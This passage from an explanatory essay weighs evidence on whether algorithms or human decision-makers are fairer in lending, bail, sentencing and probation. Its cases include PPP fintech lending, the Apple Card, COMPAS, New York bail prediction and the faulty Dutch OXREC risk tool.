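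If Bhutta and colleagues are right, the remaining human judgement in mortgage approvals adds little bias, so replacing it would remove little. They found no clear evidence that fintech lenders had smaller unexplained gaps. But these results are a poor guide to what loan officers would do alone, since they already work with software and under close legal scrutiny.

### Emergency loans to small businesses

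Automation made a much larger difference in the Paycheck Protection Program, which distributed more than $800 billion to small US businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders handled the applications for a fee. The government guaranteed every loan in full and tied its size to the firm's payroll, so lenders bore no default risk and did not have to price the loans. But they had far more applications than they could process, so they had to choose whom to serve first.

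In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) used names and locations to estimate the race of business owners for 4.2 million loans. Fintechs made 26.5% of their loans to Black-owned businesses, compared with 6.2% at the four largest banks and 3.3% at small banks, which were the least automated. This difference alone proves little, because Black owners may have applied to fintechs more often.

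Two further tests address that problem. Some smaller banks handed their loan processing to a software provider partway through the program. Their share of loans to Black-owned businesses rose by 6 percentage points compared with similar banks that did not, from a starting level of 4.4%. The increase was still 4.3 points after Howell and colleagues adjusted for loan size, location and other facts about the businesses.

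The other test used about 280,000 applications that the online marketplace Lendio had routed to banks and fintechs more or less at random. Fintechs showed no racial gap, but conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely to lend to Black-owned firms than to others. Black-owned firms routed to a conventional lender were also 5.8 points more likely to end up with no loan from any lender.

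Part of the benefit came from cheaper processing rather than objectivity. Software makes small loans worth handling and reaches places without bank branches, and both help Black-owned firms. These firms were 40 percentage points more likely than others to get their loan from a fintech, but only 12.1 points more likely when Howell and colleagues compared similar firms in similar places. Prejudice probably explains some of the rest, since automating a bank had a larger effect in areas with more hostility to Black people, as measured by racist Google searches, tests of racial attitudes and other measures.

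This is good evidence for the comparative claim, but only for a narrow kind of automation. The software checked payroll documents and moved applications along but didn't predict who would default, so the result doesn't automatically apply to credit scores. Faster processing may also have let through more misreporting, since other researchers found more signs of it in fintechs' loans, though Howell and colleagues conclude that fraud can't fully explain their findings. One of the five authors works for Ocrolus, a company that analyses documents for lenders and supplied some of the data, and Howell was an unpaid contractor there.

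The best direct comparison of loan officers with a predictive model may be a study by Will Dobbie and three colleagues of a British high-cost lender. The officers were biased against immigrant and older applicants, apparently because they were pursuing a short-term result instead of the firm's long-term profit. In a simulation on past records, a model aimed at long-term profit eliminated the bias and earned more.

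### People with thin credit files

A model with a sensible target can still predict poorly for people it has little information about. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that US credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants. ("Noise" here means error in a score, not disagreement between decision-makers.) This was mostly because these applicants' credit files contain less useful information; someone who has rarely borrowed, for example, has a "thin" file. The design of the scoring formula mattered much less. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally accurate would roughly halve the gap in mortgage approvals for disadvantaged groups.

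An invented example shows how this happens without any prejudice in the rule. Two groups each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 850 would repay. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 90%. Everyone in group A has a long credit record, but half of group B have thin files. The score doesn't distinguish between those people, so each is assigned the average chance, 85%.

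| Credit file | Estimated chance of repaying | Group A: applicants (would repay) | Group B: applicants (would repay) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and clean | 95% | 800 (760) | 400 (380) | Approve |
| Long, with missed payments | 45% | 200 (90) | 100 (45) | Reject |
| Thin | 85% | 0 | 500 (425) | Reject |

The lender rejects 90 of the 850 good borrowers in group A (11%) and 470 of the 850 in group B (55%). Yet both groups repay equally often, everyone faces the same rule, and the score is perfectly calibrated, since 85% of the people scored at 85% do repay. A calibration test would therefore not detect this disparity.

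A more sophisticated formula wouldn't help much, because thin files contain no more information for it to use. Consistent with this, Andreas Fuster and others found that machine learning could slightly narrow the gap in US mortgage denials, but was more likely to lower the estimated risk of white and Asian borrowers than of Black and Hispanic ones. Additional information, such as a record of rent payments, would help more. So would lending to some people with thin files and seeing whether they repay, much as Li and colleagues' exploring model did with unfamiliar job applicants.

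A loan officer who can ask about rent or meet the applicant won't necessarily make better decisions than a model. Using records from India, Prasanna Tantri found that a model would have lent more efficiently than officers who had such extra information, without reducing the share of loans going to disadvantaged groups.

### The Apple Card

Thin files also help explain a dispute that began in November 2019, when the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. The couple filed joint tax returns, and Hansson said that she had the better credit score. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, replied that it did not know applicants' sex when it made its decisions, but other data it used could still have acted as a proxy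 for sex.

New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. Its March 2021 report found no unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through disparate impact. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. Many of the couples who complained had assumed that shared finances meant equal credit, but the bank assessed each spouse separately. A spouse who had mostly used a card on their partner's account could have a much weaker credit history than the partner.

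The department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, but its statistical finding is still far better evidence about the model than a handful of complaints from couples. The finding doesn't support the claim that algorithms are more objective than loan officers, because the department did not test whether loan officers would have treated women better or worse. It also doesn't show that credit histories fairly measure the creditworthiness of women whose household borrowing was in a husband's name.

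### Earnest and the school default rate

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. One concerned a model that assessed applicants using their school's "cohort default rate", the share of its former students who default on federal loans within a few years of starting repayment. Two applicants with the same income, credit score and degree could get different results because former students of their schools had defaulted at different rates.

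Black and Hispanic students more often attend colleges with high default rates, partly because their families tend to have less wealth. The school's rate is therefore a proxy for race. The state alleged that using it made Earnest more likely to refuse Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones, or to offer them worse terms. It also alleged that Earnest had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, failed to test its models for disparate impact, and trained those models on arbitrary decisions by its own staff. If the last allegation is right, Earnest made the same mistake as St George's medical school.

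Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to test its models and oversee them more closely. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the default rate predicted repayment well enough to justify its use.

The CFPB removed disparate impact from federal credit rules in April 2026, after proposing the change in November 2025 (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on 21 July, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that civil rights and housing groups are challenging the rule in two lawsuits, the second filed in October by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group. Disparate-impact claims remain possible for home loans under the separate Fair Housing Act, and states can still bring cases like the one against Earnest under their own laws.

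## Criminal justice: risk scores in bail, sentencing and probation

A risk score in criminal justice estimates how likely a person is to commit another offence or miss a court date. American judges may see one when deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial and, in some states, when sentencing. Elsewhere, probation officers use scores to advise the courts. Mistakes can do more harm here than in hiring or lending, because they can contribute to jailing someone who has not been convicted or freeing someone who then hurts somebody.

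### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a risk score sold by the company Northpointe. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, checked the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 against any new charges they faced within two years. The score's errors tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of white ones. Among defendants who faced no new charges, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of the white ones. Among those who were charged again, it had rated 28.0% of the Black defendants as lower risk, compared with 47.7% of the white ones.

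Northpointe replied that the score was calibrated for both Black and white defendants, and ProPublica's own data largely support this. Among defendants COMPAS rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sides can be right, as an invented example shows. Two groups each have 1,000 defendants. In both groups, 60% of people labelled high risk reoffend, and 20% of people labelled low risk do. But 500 people reoffend in group A, compared with 300 in group B.

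| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk (of whom reoffend) | 750 (450) | 250 (150) |
| Labelled low risk (of whom reoffend) | 250 (50) | 750 (150) |
| Labelled high risk, among those who don't reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffend | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

Group A's false positive rate is four times the other group's, although both groups were treated the same. More of Group A's members reoffend, so more of them get the high-risk label, and in each group 40% of the people with that label do not reoffend.

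The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that this conflict is general. If p is the share of a group who reoffend, v the share of people labelled high risk who do, and m the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

For group A this gives 1 × 0.67 × 0.9, or 60%. If two groups have the same v and the same m but a different p, their false positive rates must differ. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores with many levels. Only equal rates of reoffending or perfect prediction would avoid the conflict. A court could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for group A, but it would then treat people with the same score differently because of their group.

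Both sides in the dispute also treated an arrest or a charge as a measure of crime. But rearrest, the target variable, depends on where police patrol as well as on what people do. Suppose that 600 people in each group reoffend, but police rearrest five in six of them in group A and half in group B. The records will show 500 reoffenders in group A and 300 in group B, as in the table, although the two groups behave identically. Neither a calibration test nor a comparison of false positive rates would detect the difference in policing, because both rely on the same arrests. The distortion is probably worst for minor offences, and ProPublica's count included misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence.

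Critics of the strong claim usually cite COMPAS first, and it does show that a score can leave race out and still produce very unequal errors between racial groups. It is much weaker evidence on the comparative claim, because neither ProPublica nor Northpointe measured how Broward County's judges would have rated the same people without the score.

### Bail in New York City

Much of the other research on judges has found flaws in their decisions. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reviews research in which Louisiana judges passed sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges had a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the least lenient fifth. Another study in the review attributes about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between Black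 and white defendants to racial discrimination.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether a model could do better than judges. They used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the model predicted missed court dates from the facts available to the judge, such as the current charge and criminal record. It did not use race. The paper calls missed court dates "crime" for short, which has led to some confusion about what its headline figures mean.

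There is no record of what detained defendants would have done if a judge had released them. Li and colleagues' study of job applicants has the same gap for applicants who were turned down.

The first part of the study avoids this problem. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. If strict judges ranked defendants as the model does, they would also jail the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges release, whose behavior after release is on record. Instead, strict judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk. Compared with the most lenient fifth, the other judges jailed 13 percentage points more defendants and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. Jailing people in order of predicted risk could have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points.

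The famous figures come from the second part, which simulates replacing every judge's decision with the model's ranking. Kleinberg and colleagues used similar defendants whom judges had released to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Missed court dates would fall by about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could jail about 42% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. These estimates would be too optimistic if judges had jailed people for good reasons that the records leave out, but the results were similar under fairly extreme assumptions about such reasons. They were also similar in data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties.

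The simulated policy could also lower the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail, but Kleinberg and colleagues claim this only for an "appropriately done" ranking. Leaving race out of the model doesn't automatically produce this reduction, so somebody has to design the release rule to achieve it and accept any loss of accuracy.

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a judge would release a given defendant, in effect summarizing the judges' usual habits. Releasing defendants in order of their predicted chance of release worked much better than the judges' actual decisions, even though the judges could see the defendants and hear the lawyers. When judges departed from their usual pattern, they mostly added noise to their decisions.

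These results come from a simulation, and no New York judge used the model to make decisions. The simulation also assumes that courts would always follow the model's ranking, which no court has proposed and which Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend. They expect judges to use such a model as an aid.

### When judges can overrule the score

Judges do overrule algorithmic recommendations, often with worse results. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges receive a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. It compared pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, under each judge with what would have occurred if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Matching the share released kept judges from looking worse merely for being lenient.

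Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The remaining 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. (These figures are partly estimates too, since the behaviour of jailed defendants is missing here as well.)

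The better judges had similar politics to the others and about as much experience, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay. The weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. Angelova and colleagues therefore doubt that one policy on overrides would suit every judge.

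Overrides can also widen a racial gap that the score did not create. In 2011 Kentucky made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, though judges could still require bail if they gave a reason. The economist Alex Albright found that racial disparities grew after the change. Judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants, and judges in whiter counties followed it more closely. Overrides in Allegheny County had narrowed the gap, so the effect of human discretion seems to depend on who exercises it.

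### OXREC in the Netherlands

A Dutch case raises the more basic question of whether the software calculates the score correctly. Since 2018, staff at the Dutch probation service have used a tool called OXREC when advising prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted people. They answer 13 questions on subjects such as age, drug use and income. The software adds up a weight for each answer and converts the total into a percentage chance of reoffending. For general reoffending within two years, under 30% counts as low risk and 50% or more as high.

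In February 2026 the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate published a report on the service's algorithms, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"). According to the foreword, the service used them to make its advice as objective as possible, to stop staff from relying on gut feeling and to guard against unconscious bias.

The inspectors read the code and found that OXREC had never calculated the intended figure. The software had swapped the formula for prisoners with the formula for everyone else, so it understated the risk of prisoners and overstated the risk of people who had not been in prison. It also gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 in the calculation for general reoffending. A third error classed people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners, so the swap gave them the correct formula.

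Other defects came from deliberate choices. Researchers at Oxford University had built the model using data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, and it originally included migration background as a factor. To avoid discrimination, the Dutch service stopped recording each person's background and instead gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for having a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. Data on severe mental illness were missing, so the software scored everyone as having none. In a Dutch test before the launch, the model had a 68% chance of scoring a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, compared with 75% in Sweden and 50% for random guessing.

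To estimate the effect of the error, the inspectors ran all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through the correct and the faulty calculation. The faulty one put 21% of combinations in the wrong risk category for general reoffending (14% too low and 7% too high) and 6% for violent reoffending. The Inspectorate's press release, reposted as *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), rounded the 21% up to about a quarter of the service's recommendations. *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Tweede Kamer, 2026) records that when a member of parliament repeated that figure, the state secretary for justice answered with the 21% and the 6%.

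The simulation gave rare combinations of answers as much weight as common ones, so the true share of people could be higher or lower than 21% or a quarter. For the same reason, it is uncertain whether OXREC mostly understated risk, as the Inspectorate says. The swap overstated risk for people who had not been in prison, and the simulation did not account for their share of the service's clients.

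Meanwhile, the service was teaching its staff to trust the tool. A training podcast told them that their judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It suggested that if OXREC rated the risk "low" and they thought it was "medium", they might check whether the score was within a point or two of the boundary and adjust their view. Staff saw the score immediately before entering their final judgement, which matched OXREC's in 78% of cases. That figure doesn't show how often they deferred to the tool, since they might have reached the same view anyway. The service's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, nevertheless states that there is always meaningful human intervention.

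Two of OXREC's 13 questions cover a person's income and a score for their neighbourhood, both of which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards as likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its standards, a public body may use them only if it can show, among other things, that they substantially improve the predictions and that no reasonable alternative exists. The law professor Gijs van Dijck warned about the neighbourhood score in 2020. The minister responsible replied that the score selected people by socio-economic status, not by ethnicity, but a measure of socio-economic status can still be a proxy for ethnicity.

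State Secretary Van Bruggen later gave a more careful defence in *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), agreeing that both variables are statistically related to reoffending and that ignoring such factors could make the estimates less realistic. Van Bruggen also accepted that using them needs a justification, and said the service would remove them only if they proved discriminatory. The case for keeping the neighbourhood score looks weak. The probation service had said that the score changes the result by only 0 to 2% on average, so dropping it would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. Nobody has measured what income contributes, or whether OXREC treats people with a migration background worse.

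The service paused OXREC on 12 February 2026. According to *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), the service had corrected the swapped formulas the previous autumn and intended to bring the tool back after further repairs. In the meantime, staff would assess risk themselves, with a colleague checking their work.

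The inspectors did not examine how much OXREC had changed the service's advice, or how prosecutors and judges had used that advice. The ministry thinks nobody can find this out now, because nobody can reconstruct what a probation officer would have concluded with a correct score. The inspectors also did not compare OXREC with unaided staff. Even the faulty version might have predicted better than unaided staff did, though the podcast's coin toss is not evidence for that.

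### Whether poor construction is to blame

OXREC fits Ludwig and Mullainathan's argument that algorithms in criminal justice fail because of "shoddy construction", meaning bad human decisions about how to build and use them, and that nothing in machine learning makes such failures inevitable. They consider algorithms fragile, because one poor design choice can ruin the result, but easier to diagnose and repair than a judge's psychology. Both economists worked on the New York bail study and acknowledge funding for building an algorithm for the city, so they have some stake in this view.

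The argument that algorithms are easier to correct than judges fits OXREC very well. The swapped formulas were a plain mistake, and the service corrected them within months of hearing about them, whereas no one knows how to stop football results from affecting a judge's decisions. The argument fits COMPAS less well because better data and a better target might narrow the gap in error rates, but as long as recorded reoffending differs between groups, no imperfect score can satisfy both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's. Choosing between the tests means deciding who should bear the errors, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

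Ludwig and Mullainathan also blame weak regulation, which gives the people who build and buy algorithms little reason to check them. OXREC's correct formula and weights were in a published paper, but the errors stayed in the probation service's code for seven years.
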